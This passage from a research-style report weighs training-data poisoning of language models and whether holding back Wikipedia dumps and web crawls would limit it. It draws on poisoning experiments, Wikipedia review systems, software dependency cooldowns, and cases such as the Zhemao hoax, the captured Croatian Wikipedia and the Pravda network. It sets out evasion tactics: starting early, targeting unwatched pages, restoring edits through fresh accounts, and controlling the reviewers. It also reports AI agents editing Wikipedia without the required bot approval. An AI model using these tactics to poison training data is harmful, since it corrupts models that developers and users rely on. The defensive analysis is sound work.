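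An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, without planting a backdoor, faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share of poison matters, so a review that removes 90% of it divides the damage by 10^a, and adding clean text helps too. A hold that does little against a cheap backdoor could therefore still be quite effective against large-scale vandalism.

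### No direct comparison of held and unheld data

None of these experiments compared models trained on the same data with and without a hold. Souly's and Hu's groups added poison directly to the corpus. Graf's group measured how much poison gets through the filters, but then trained its models on fixed doses. Any estimate of how much a hold protects a model therefore has to combine a pass rate from one kind of study with the amount of poison needed from another, as the n/p calculation for Wikipedia edits does.

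Graf and colleagues propose that developers compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. This check would fit naturally into a hold, but they didn't test it, and it would also flag many ordinary comments.

Researchers could test quarantine directly without putting anything harmful online. They could add simulated bad edits to their own copy of an old Wikipedia snapshot, then remove some of them after delays drawn from the real revert records. They could then train one small model on the snapshot as first frozen and another on the version corrected after a day or a week. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data to learn which ones survive. A developer with a quarantine process could send the same backdoors through it first, which would also show how many the reviewers catch.

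## Systems that already make contributions wait

None of the training experiments included a hold, but some Wikipedia editions have held back edits by untrusted users since 2008, and many software developers now wait before installing new releases. Their experience gives some idea of how long review takes and which bad contributions get through despite the wait.

### Review before readers see an edit

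The Wikimedia Foundation and its German chapter developed Flagged Revisions, an extension of Wikipedia's software for reviewing edits before publication. Readers see a trusted editor's changes at once, but changes by someone with no account or a very new one wait in a queue. Readers continue to see the last approved version until a volunteer with review rights approves, amends or reverts the edit. Each community decides whom to trust. German Wikipedia automatically gives an account trusted status after 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

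*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) covers 17 of the 24 Wikipedia language editions that had adopted the system, including German, Russian, Polish and Arabic. English Wikipedia uses a similar system on a much smaller scale.

The researchers counted edits each month for a year before and a year after each edition switched the system on. They used an interrupted time series, a method that checks whether a count departs from its earlier trend at a known date. In outline, the model was

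Y = (the wiki's own trend) + β₁·F + β₂·F·t

where Y is the monthly count, t is the number of months since adoption, and F is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the sudden jump at adoption and β₂ is the change in slope. No slope change was statistically significant, so the table gives only the jumps. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much each wiki's count usually varied, because some of these wikis receive thousands of edits a year and others millions.

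| Monthly measure | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The three drops in the first row are large and statistically very clear, but they are measured in standard deviations, not percentages. If a count switched from one steady level to another halfway through the two years, it would fall by 2 standard deviations whether the drop was 10% or 90%. A drop of 1.78 therefore means that the change was sharp and consistent, but it doesn't measure the change's absolute size.

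The drop also follows partly from the system's design. Before adoption, readers could see every edit that editors later rejected. Afterwards, an untrusted edit that a reviewer rejected never became visible, so it was no longer counted. The result does show that reviewers weren't approving everything, because an edit they approved and someone later reverted would still have counted. But it doesn't cover bad edits that reviewers approved and nobody reverted, which are the ones a careful poisoner would try to write.

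Tran and colleagues had expected review to make untrusted editors more careful, but they found little sign of this. The share of edits rejected hardly changed in either untrusted group. People without accounts did edit less. Tran and colleagues report that this result wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the decline is probably real. The study could have missed smaller losses elsewhere, since it could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

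The effect on newcomers was small. The researchers examined nearly two million people who first edited within 90 days of the switch, and checked whether each returned for another session within 60 days. Before the switch, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never became public returned. The researchers estimated that the switch lowered this rate by about 2%.

Reviewers had a heavier burden. When a wiki switched the system on, old edits by untrusted users also went into the queue, so reviewers began with a backlog. After that, the wait depended on the number of reviewers. At the time of the study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days, so a week's hold would have ended before its reviewers had reached half of these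 edits.

The Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting requests for new deployments of Flagged Revisions in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time each one required. No Wikimedia wiki has newly installed the extension since 2014, according to MediaWiki's *Flagged Revisions* page. The code has no regular maintainer. According to a Wikimedia Phabricator ticket, a feature that shows readers only approved versions of templates contributed to a general outage on March 6, 2024. On Arabic Wikipedia, the feature's database table had grown larger than the table that lists every revision of English Wikipedia.

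### The dumps carry the latest version

Flagged Revisions protects training data only if the dumps contain the approved version of each article, and they almost certainly don't. Wikipedia's export code, which Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* reproduces, has a "current" mode that selects each page's latest revision without checking whether anyone has approved it. It also has a "stable" mode for approved versions, but the core software doesn't define how to find them, so the export stops with an error unless an extension does. The newer exports draw on a table of each page's current version, so they probably include unapproved edits too.

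Suppose someone adds a false sentence to a Russian article and it waits 13 days for review. Readers never see it, but any snapshot made in those 13 days will include it. The queue may even make the snapshot less safe, because ordinary readers who might have noticed and removed the sentence are looking at the older text.

Programs that collect articles directly can make the same mistake. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement basepage.stable_revision() in Pywikibot* is an open request for a function that fetches approved versions. Pywikibot is a common toolkit for Wikipedia bots, and its existing function returns the most recent revision, even on the German and Finnish editions, where readers see the approved one by default.

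Developers could solve this problem themselves by taking the last approved version of each article. Wikimedia published a database table of reviewed revisions alongside the dumps, and Tran and colleagues used that table for their study. Developers could match it against the full-history files to find the approved versions. The existing review queue would then serve as a quarantine for training data, without extra work for the reviewers.

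The commercial feeds make it easier to spot an unapproved edit than to replace it. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, each article arrives as its latest revision, with a field that marks whether that revision is approved. For the revision before it, the feed gives only an identifying number and a length. A customer who wants the previous text must either have a saved copy or fetch it separately, and that revision may not have been approved either.

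### New articles and the 90-day limit

English Wikipedia lets anyone with an established account publish a new article immediately, but it can delay the article's appearance in search engines. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, a new article carries an instruction telling search engines not to index it until a volunteer has checked that it meets Wikipedia's core content policies or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first.

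In 2012, English Wikipedia's editors decided that new articles should stay out of search engines until someone had reviewed them. When engineers implemented the rule in 2016, they compromised by limiting the wait to 90 days, assuming reviewers would get to every article by then. Reviewers later asked for a longer or unlimited period because they couldn't keep up with a backlog of 14,000 articles, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki* records that the request was declined.

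Volunteers periodically organize drives to reduce the backlog. Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* for April 2024 reports that an October drive cut the backlog from 11,626 articles to 7,609. By the start of the next drive, in January 2024, the backlog had grown to 13,650.

A quarantine for training data would also need a rule for material that nobody has reviewed when the hold ends. Flagged Revisions keeps an edit hidden until someone approves it, however long that takes, while the new-article rule lets an unreviewed article through after 90 days. An attacker can exploit the second kind of rule by writing an article on a subject that reviewers are slow to reach and waiting out the 90 days.

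The new-article rule also doesn't apply to dumps, which include a new article from the first snapshot after its creation. Wikimedia Enterprise gives its customers the no-index instruction as a separate field, which developers could use to leave out new, unreviewed articles. Developers using the free dumps would have to reconstruct that field.

### Longer holds for riskier edits

Wikimedia has considered selling versions of its wikis that include edits only after a delay. *Okapi* (RBrounley_WMF, 2020), a September 2020 proposal on the foundation's task tracker, reported that large companies were accidentally copying vandalism before editors could remove it. It proposed publishing five versions of each wiki, ranging from fresh to safe. The freshest would include every edit immediately. In the second, an edit that passed an automatic vandalism check would wait five minutes, and an edit by someone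 without an account would wait 30 minutes unless that person had made at least five edits. In the safest version, the waits would be six hours and one day, and the exemption would require 100 edits.

Other Wikimedia staff liked the aim but criticized almost every number. One wrote that "6 hours for all projects is most likely wrong", because the speed of review depends on how many people read an article, how many editors watch it and how active the wiki is. An earlier commenter had pointed out that the speed also depends on the time of day on small wikis, where most editors live in the same region. Another warned that attackers could make harmless edits to reach the required count. An editor without an account is also identified only by an IP address, which many people may share.

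Nobody in the discussion had a good way to test the system. The obvious test was to measure how much known vandalism got into each version, but the main way to identify that vandalism was with the automatic scores, which were part of the system being tested. More basically, the scores were good at detecting slurs and spam but couldn't detect errors such as a wrong release date for a COVID-19 vaccine.

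The researchers recommended giving customers the separate measurements and letting them set their own rules. Wikimedia Enterprise now does this. Its *What are Credibility Signals* describes measurements that include the editor's experience, the number of people watching the article, and a revert-risk score, which estimates the probability that editors will undo the revision. It says these measurements are not filters, rankings or judgments of whether an edit is good. Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog* dates the current version of the revert-risk score to May 2024.

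A developer could use the score to set a different hold for each edit, such as a day for low-risk edits and a month for high-risk ones. In one example from the documentation, a bot's edit reformatting a link received a revert risk of 16%. In another, an edit received 74%, and a cautious customer might prefer to wait for the next revision.

The number of good edits that such a rule delays depends on its threshold. For a moderation tool, engineers calculated a separate threshold for each wiki that would flag 15% of good edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A hold based on these thresholds would only delay those edits, which is a less serious problem than deleting them.

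A larger drawback is that the score predicts reverts, and the edits with the highest scores are probably the ones editors would notice quickly anyway, so a longer hold may add little protection. Edits that take longer to revert are more likely to look ordinary to both people and software, and those would get the short hold. An attacker could also publish trial edits and look up their scores. It might work better to base the hold on how many people are likely to see the page, with the longest wait for articles that few editors watch.

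### Waiting before installing new software

The largest recent trial of waiting involves software. Most programs rely on packages, which are reusable code that other people wrote. Developers download them from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and automatic tools tell them when a new version comes out. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and some projects will install it within minutes.

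In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm author into giving up a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments made through a browser. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that people noticed the attack and npm removed the files after about two hours.

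A cooldown is a rule that a project won't adopt a release until it has been public for a set time. In November 2025, the developer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns by examining ten attacks, eight of which had lasted less than a week. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) quotes his conclusion that waiting would stop most highly visible attacks, though not all attackers. A day later, *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) replied that the only true part of Woodruff's claim was that cooldowns are easy.

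Ten attacks are too few to settle the argument. Even if Woodruff had chosen them at random, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%. The attacks had also attracted attention, and a malicious release that nobody has found can't appear on the list. The Wikipedia revert records likewise omit bad edits that nobody has found.

Makers of software tools adopted the idea quickly. For JavaScript, pnpm and Yarn added a minimum age for packages in September 2025, Bun in October and npm itself in February 2026. Python's uv added a rolling delay in December 2025, pip followed during 2026, and Ruby's Bundler added one in June 2026. The delays vary widely. Microsoft's code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating most extensions, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing a routine upgrade.

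GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has a tool called Dependabot that proposes updates to a project's packages. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing any update that isn't a security fix. It had offered an optional cooldown since July 2025, and GitHub announced the new default on July 14, 2026, according to *dependency-cooldowns* (Willison, 2026).

GitHub justifies the three-day cooldown by citing a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026. GitHub says a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases, and names four packages whose registries removed the bad versions within hours. It doesn't say how many of the 21 attacks would have lasted longer than three days. GitHub also counted more than 6,500 new warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. That count shows how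 common malicious packages are, but not how long each one was available.

The only systematic study of cooldowns measures adoption. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, started with the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects and found 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown, and none had abandoned it entirely.

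The researchers could identify a reason for 92 of the 135 decisions, and security played a part in 83. Of the 75 projects that mentioned only security, 43 acted because an automatic checker flagged that they had no cooldown. Projects set the delay separately for each kind of package, and 64% of the general delays were seven days. Seven days is also the default in zizmor, a popular checker, so the choice may reflect that default more than how long attacks last.

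Tanaka and colleagues say that the effects of cooldowns remain unknown. A good test would compare how often malicious releases reached projects with and without one. The study also describes a kind of configuration error that could disable a quarantine. One project's configuration file appeared to impose a four-day wait, but Dependabot applied none because the project had written "default" instead of "default-days".

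### Patient attacks and urgent fixes

GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant until the wait is over, a package author who sabotages their own work, or a compromised build system. It argues that waiting still stops a common kind of attack with little effort, and that other defenses have to deal with the rest. GitHub also recommends reviewing updates and limiting what installation programs can do.

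Waiting can also delay a security fix, which gives attackers time to read about the flaw and exploit it. Willison suggests paying special attention to security advisories, and Dependabot lets security updates skip the cooldown. Such an exemption is safest when someone other than the release's publisher decides what is urgent. Otherwise, an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix.

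The hold that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia already exempts reverts by trusted editors.

Some vendors object that release dates are a poor measure of danger. *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, by Sonatype, which sells a product that inspects releases, accepts a short delay as a fallback but argues that waiting doesn't identify malicious behavior. Rivera (2026) makes a similar argument for ActiveState, another vendor, in *A Cooldown Is Not a Sourcing Strategy*, a reply to an article by the security vendor Datadog that recommended cooldowns. All three companies have something to gain from the debate, but the basic point is sound, because a release that nobody inspects during the wait is just as dangerous afterwards.

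### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns may work only while other people don't use them, because those who wait rely on those who don't to install the bad release, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, an attack that would have been discovered on the first day might not be discovered until the eighth.

The usual reply is that attacks can be found before they harm anyone. In a forum thread about *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a commenter argued that security companies scan new releases because finding an attack is good publicity. Their scanners can read the files as soon as they are public, without installing them on anyone's working computer. Even the free-rider essay says that these scanners are getting better and that giving them more time would help.

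The strength of this reply depends on who found the past attacks, and neither GitHub's article nor the published summaries of Woodruff's ten cases give that breakdown. The detection times also come from a period when few projects waited. Tanaka and colleagues found that 91% of the popular projects in their study still had no cooldown in April 2026, and they cite an estimate that Dependabot handles more than 65% of automated package updates on GitHub, so GitHub's new default changed those conditions. Attacks should start to last longer if victims find most of them, but little should change if scanners do. Data from 2027 may show which is true.

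The free-rider essay proposes moving the wait to the registry. Authors would upload a release as usual, but the registry would hold it for a few days before letting the public install it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the files, volunteers could try them, and the registry could notify all the package's authors that a release was coming. An author whose account had been stolen would then have a chance to stop the release. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes most new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" collection.

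A central wait also covers people who forget to set one up. Someone whose project has a cooldown can bypass it by installing a package directly from the command line. According to the essay, a recent attack on the Python package litellm could have reached people this way.

### From packages to training data

Delaying the release of a Wikipedia dump would be like a wait at the registry, because the publisher would impose it once for everyone. A developer who privately quarantines a dump is like a project with its own cooldown. A central delay seems better for training data too, because Wikimedia knows its trusted editors and could make the corrections once. Otherwise, dozens of developers would have to repeat the work, and many wouldn't bother.

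The free-rider problem is much less serious for Wikipedia dumps. People find bad edits by reading the live encyclopedia, not by training models on it, so they would keep finding them even if every developer waited. Pre-publication review lacks this advantage because it hides the edit from readers who might have reported it. A hold on an ordinary web page likewise helps only if someone is reading the page and can get it corrected.

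In both cases, it matters when the wait starts. For one type of package, GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the code change, not the date of publication. An attacker or an ordinary author could publish a version 100 days after preparing it, and it would already have passed a seven-day cooldown. A quarantine that relied on the date printed on a web page would have the same weakness. Counting from when the collector first saw the text, as Wang and Feizi suggest for their voting defense, avoids this.

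The package figures are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would find poisoned text. A malicious package has to do something on the victim's computer, such as contact an unfamiliar server, read passwords or alter a payment address. A scanner can search for that code, run it in isolation and record what it does. Once one person finds it, the registry can remove that version before anyone still waiting installs it.

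A poisoned document may be just an ordinary sentence that favors one car maker over another. It has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, usually along with many similar documents, and even then a backdoor appears only with the right trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that some poison takes effect only when clean data is mixed in, so training a small model on the suspect batch isn't a reliable substitute for running a package in isolation.

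Package releases are also easier to check. Each has a name, a version number and a previous version for comparison, and a security company can win customers by finding a bad one. Wikipedia revisions have most of these features, but not the commercial reward. A comment on an obscure website usually has none of them, so it could sit in quarantine for months without anyone having a reason to look at it.

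## How attackers respond to a waiting period

No major publisher of training data is known to impose a hold, so nobody has yet seen attackers adapt to one. But people have been getting false text past Wikipedia's editors for two decades, usually for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of their methods would work just as well against a hold. Other people publish false text on their own websites, where nobody else can revert it.

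### Starting early and writing plausibly

Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, mixing real people and places with invented events. One article described an invented silver mine at Kashin, a real town, down to its soil and refining methods. Another, almost as long as a novel, covered three Tatar uprisings that never happened. Zhemao cited a nonexistent translation of a real historian's work and falsely claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University. Early in 2022, another editor gave her an award for her work.

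Chinese Wikipedia's editors checked that articles had sources and weren't copied, but they generally didn't check whether an obscure source supported the text. In June 2022, a novelist named Yifan, who was researching a book, noticed that Russian Wikipedia's articles on the subjects Zhemao had written about were much shorter or missing. Yifan asked Russian speakers to check the references and published the results. Zhemao apologized, and volunteers deleted most of the articles that month.

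A hold would have done little against the Zhemao hoax. An article from 2012 would have been in every snapshot for ten years. A one-month hold would have corrected only the snapshots frozen in the last month before the deletions, and a one-year hold would still have left about nine years of bad ones. An attacker like this has to start earlier by the length of the hold and write text that goes undetected for that long. Zhemao spent years on her articles, but a language model can now produce detailed invented history quickly, so the effort is a smaller barrier than it was.

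The comparison that exposed the hoax would help more than a longer wait. A program could flag articles much longer than their equivalents in the language of the country concerned, and someone who reads that language could check a few references. Keeping a record of who wrote each passage would also help. After the hoax came out, volunteers went through Zhemao's edits to more than 300 articles, which a developer couldn't easily have done with training text that no longer carried editors' names.

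### Choosing quiet pages

A hoax on a rarely visited page can last for years with almost no effort from its author. On May 29, 2005, someone without an account created a two-sentence English Wikipedia article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god. The name was probably "Jared Owens" with the spacing changed. The author was active for eleven minutes and cited no sources. Nobody spotted the hoax until November 2014, and editors deleted it the following March.

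Few of the hoaxes that editors eventually catch last this long, but an attacker can plant many and needs only some to survive. A hold does little more than delay this attacker, because hardly anyone reads the pages during the wait. A stricter rule would exclude any article that no trusted editor has looked at, however old it is. Even a quick look might have caught Jar'Edo Wens. But the rule would also exclude many harmless articles on obscure subjects, particularly in languages with few reviewers.

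### Becoming the reviewer

In a small language edition of Wikipedia, an attacker may be able to take over the reviewing. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Its article on the Jasenovac concentration camp called the place a collection and labor camp and played down the number of victims. Fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month on the site in 2014, so a few determined editors could dominate it.

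The Wikimedia Foundation found that the group appeared to be real-life friends and political allies, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. One administrator, known as Kubura, ran about 80 accounts. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones (2021) reports that an editor in the discussion that led to Kubura's November 2020 ban described an "army of socks" (Wikipedia slang for Sybil accounts).

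A hold that accepts corrections from trusted editors could have made this worse. The administrators were the trusted editors, so the publisher would have copied their reverts into the snapshot, including those that removed accurate text. Under pre-publication review, the same administrators would have approved the edits. Such a group can wait out a hold with no extra effort. Gaining control takes most of the effort, and a Croatian newspaper columnist dated the start of the takeover to 2009, two years before the period that the researchers describe.

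A national newspaper put the problem on its front page in September 2013, and the education minister told students to avoid the site, but the group kept control for about seven more years. A developer who followed the news could have dropped the whole edition in 2013, but most of the discarded material would have been good. When experts examined 250 of its articles in 2011, they rated 85% satisfactory.

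Comparing articles on contested subjects with those in other editions would have been less wasteful. Kharazian and colleagues chose the Serbian Wikipedia for comparison because it was similar in size and age and faced similar pressure, but didn't fail in the same way. A publisher could also ask editors from outside an edition to confirm corrections on such subjects. That is feasible for Croatian, which speakers of Serbian and Bosnian can read, but much harder for a language with no close relatives.

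### Repeating an edit through many accounts

Kubura used multiple accounts to look like many people. Zhemao did the same with at least four accounts, and posed as a doctoral student at Peking University on one of them. Another had edits going back to 2010, but she took it over only in 2019, so an account's age is weak evidence of who is using it now.

Neither of them is known to have used extra accounts to keep restoring text while a snapshot was running, but this tactic would weaken randomized timing more than any other. When the publisher copies pages in random order over 24 hours, a single edit has roughly a 17% chance of getting into the snapshot. If the attacker returns every hour with a fresh account and restores the text wherever editors have removed it, the same revert curve implies that the text is on the page for at least 40% of the run. Its chance of getting in therefore more than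 doubles. This assumes editors respond to each restoration as slowly as to the first edit, but they would probably respond faster, block the accounts or lock the page.

Repeatedly restoring reverted text achieves much less against a hold. Once a trusted editor reverts the text, the publisher can remove it from the frozen copy, however often the attacker puts it back on the live page. But the publisher's program has to act on that first trusted revert. If it only checks whether the text is on the live page when the hold ends, the attacker can still get the text released by restoring it just before the check.

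A publisher that randomizes its timing could treat repeated restoration of an edit as a warning and take the last version from before the dispute began. Limiting how much new accounts can edit would also make each attempt take more effort.

All of these defenses depend on how quickly people review edits, and automated editing now adds to reviewers' work. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) covers an October 2026 report in which the foundation said that AI agents run by OpenAI had tried to edit Wikipedia without the approval its rules require for bots. The edits never went live, and some seem to have been attempts to fetch data from other websites through a citation tool. The report is not evidence of poisoning, but the foundation pointed out that volunteers and staff have to find and undo this kind of activity. If this extra work slows reviewers down, a hold has to be longer to catch the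 same share of bad edits.

### Deleting good text during the hold

A hold also gives an attacker time to remove accurate content. Suppose a publisher freezes the encyclopedia on March 1 and applies every revert that anyone makes over the next week. In the last few minutes of that week, an attacker could undo the edit that added an accurate paragraph. Editors would soon restore the paragraph on the live page, but it would still be missing from the release.

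Accepting corrections only from trusted editors stops ordinary accounts from using this route. The nearest documented case of the wrong people having that trust is the Croatian Wikipedia, where administrators reverted, blocked and banned editors who disagreed with them. They did this to control what readers saw. There is no known case of someone deleting text to keep it out of a training snapshot.

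Two limits would reduce the damage that a captured or stolen trusted account could do. The publisher could apply a revert only if it undoes an edit from shortly before the freeze, so an attacker couldn't use the hold to remove a paragraph that had stood for years. It could also ignore reverts from the final day, since other editors wouldn't have had time to object. A serious drawback of the first limit is that it would also leave old hoaxes like Zhemao's in place.

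### Publishing where nobody reviews

An attacker can avoid Wikipedia's editors by running their own website. The largest known example that might be aimed at AI is the Pravda network, which copies posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and late October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages.

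VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, with little visible effect. CheckFirst's totals average about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 in 2026.

Waiting for corrections is pointless here, because only the people who published the pages can change them. But a hold can still help if somebody investigates the source in the meantime. CheckFirst's count starts eight months before VIGINUM exposed the network, so a developer who had held a crawl from the summer of 2023 until the following spring could have removed the sites by name before training.

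*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual language model whose developers used a filter of this kind. They removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier use of this approach against state propaganda in training data.

A blocklist stops working once the operators move to new domains. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) argues that Russia's propaganda operators deliberately make their infrastructure easy to replace, and that damage to it hasn't weakened the country's influence. Since the Pravda sites copy their articles, a developer could search for new domains that carry the same text. This would find replacement sites sooner than waiting for an agency to name them, but it would also flag honest sites that quote the same news agencies.

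Other operators have planned their own encyclopedias. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. The files include a proposal for an Armenian clone of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly claims on its most-read pages. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which the sites' hosting company had recently suspended. If developers trusted every wiki as much as they trust Wikipedia, they would be relying on reviewers who might work for the attacker.

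### What reached training data

It is less clear how much of this material models have trained on. The best evidence is in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The Pravda site publishes a list of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find. However, developers who use Common Crawl may have filtered these pages out.

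The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned the articles, because most of them appeared after the December 2023 knowledge cut-off of the large open model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Instead, they tested older propaganda by giving the model an article's opening sentence and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

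This is strong evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, although the copy may have come from another site. But RT publishes under its own name, so a developer could have excluded it without any investigation.

The same test recovered nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The pages may still have been in the training data, because models mostly memorize text they see many times. Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, accidentally kept its news articles out of Common Crawl by loading them through JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run. The archive contained empty pages instead.

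DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew future models and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to compromise one. But that finding was for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, so it is a poor guide to how many articles would change a model's answers about Ukraine. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted were more like propaganda, and they mostly faded after instruction tuning.

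In the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports much bigger numbers, including nearly two million documents in Common Crawl for 2024 and about 29,000 in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia. Many of these may come from ordinary newspapers, because "Pravda" means "truth" and appears in the names of well-known news outlets in both Ukraine and Slovakia. About two-thirds of the documents whose language Brandizzi analyzed were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and only 2.68% of all the documents counted as clear propaganda.

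In March 2025, researchers also found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, using a search method described in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer* that such material may later end up in training data. The links probably matter little, since scripts that turn wiki pages into plain text usually drop web addresses. A false sentence next to a link would remain, but a hold could give Wikipedia's editors time to remove it.

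### False text in live search answers

Most of the alarming figures about chatbots and propaganda come from tests of the chatbots' answers. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question. A false page can therefore affect an answer soon after someone publishes it, without any training, and holding back training data can't prevent that.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as a finding about training data. But readers can't tell from an answer alone whether the chatbot learned a claim in training or found it online while answering.

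*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites. Nearly all the answers with links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and nearly all were replies to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers blame data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage, more than deliberate manipulation. Both explanations could be true, since a propagandist can look for such gaps on purpose.

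The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher rate. The group asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news had barely covered, and each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the difference from 5%, and "contested" is also a looser standard than "false". The group suggests a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude when they search.

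TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who openly try to feed future models enough bad information to make them less useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. The movement's best-documented success was also in live search. Posts in a coordinated campaign claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the claim. The error has since disappeared, and the episode doesn't show that any model trained on the posts.

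A reviewer could easily catch posts like these during a hold, such as the one claiming that Vice President JD Vance died at age 205. A developer could also exclude the whole group. Waiting for Reddit to remove the posts wouldn't work, because the company regards the group as satire and has taken no action against it. Members who posted believable claims in ordinary discussions would be much harder to find.

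### Which campaigns come to light

The known cases are a skewed sample. Yifan found the Kashin mine by chance, and a hoaxer who wrote ten careful articles instead of 200 might still be undiscovered. Journalists also have little reason to report the many hoaxes that editors delete within a day. The cases therefore show that certain methods can work, but not how often they do.

Few of the people involved were clearly trying to poison a model. Zhemao said she had invented new articles to fill the gaps in earlier ones, and the Croatian administrators were writing for Croatian readers. Researchers mostly infer the Pravda network's aim from its behavior. A report in the AI Incident Database points to the huge output of poorly designed sites that don't seem meant to attract human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, writes of a "likelihood" that the articles are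 reaching training data, while DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network intends to influence models. But a network with few readers might also exist to influence search rankings, or to let a contractor charge for volume.

The Social Design Agency's files are more direct evidence of intent. Baker and Bengani report that a plan for Germany, dated January 15, 2026, included a goal to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on a monthly schedule, so "train" may mean getting chatbots to repeat the articles. The plan also describes only what the agency hoped to do, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

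Intent matters a lot for predicting how attackers would respond to a hold, though it matters little to a developer deciding whether to remove a false page. Someone who writes for human readers has no reason to care when a snapshot is taken, but someone who wants to poison a model can read the publisher's description of the hold and plan around it. That attacker may get past the hold more easily than any of the people in these cases would have.

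## What waiting costs in freshness

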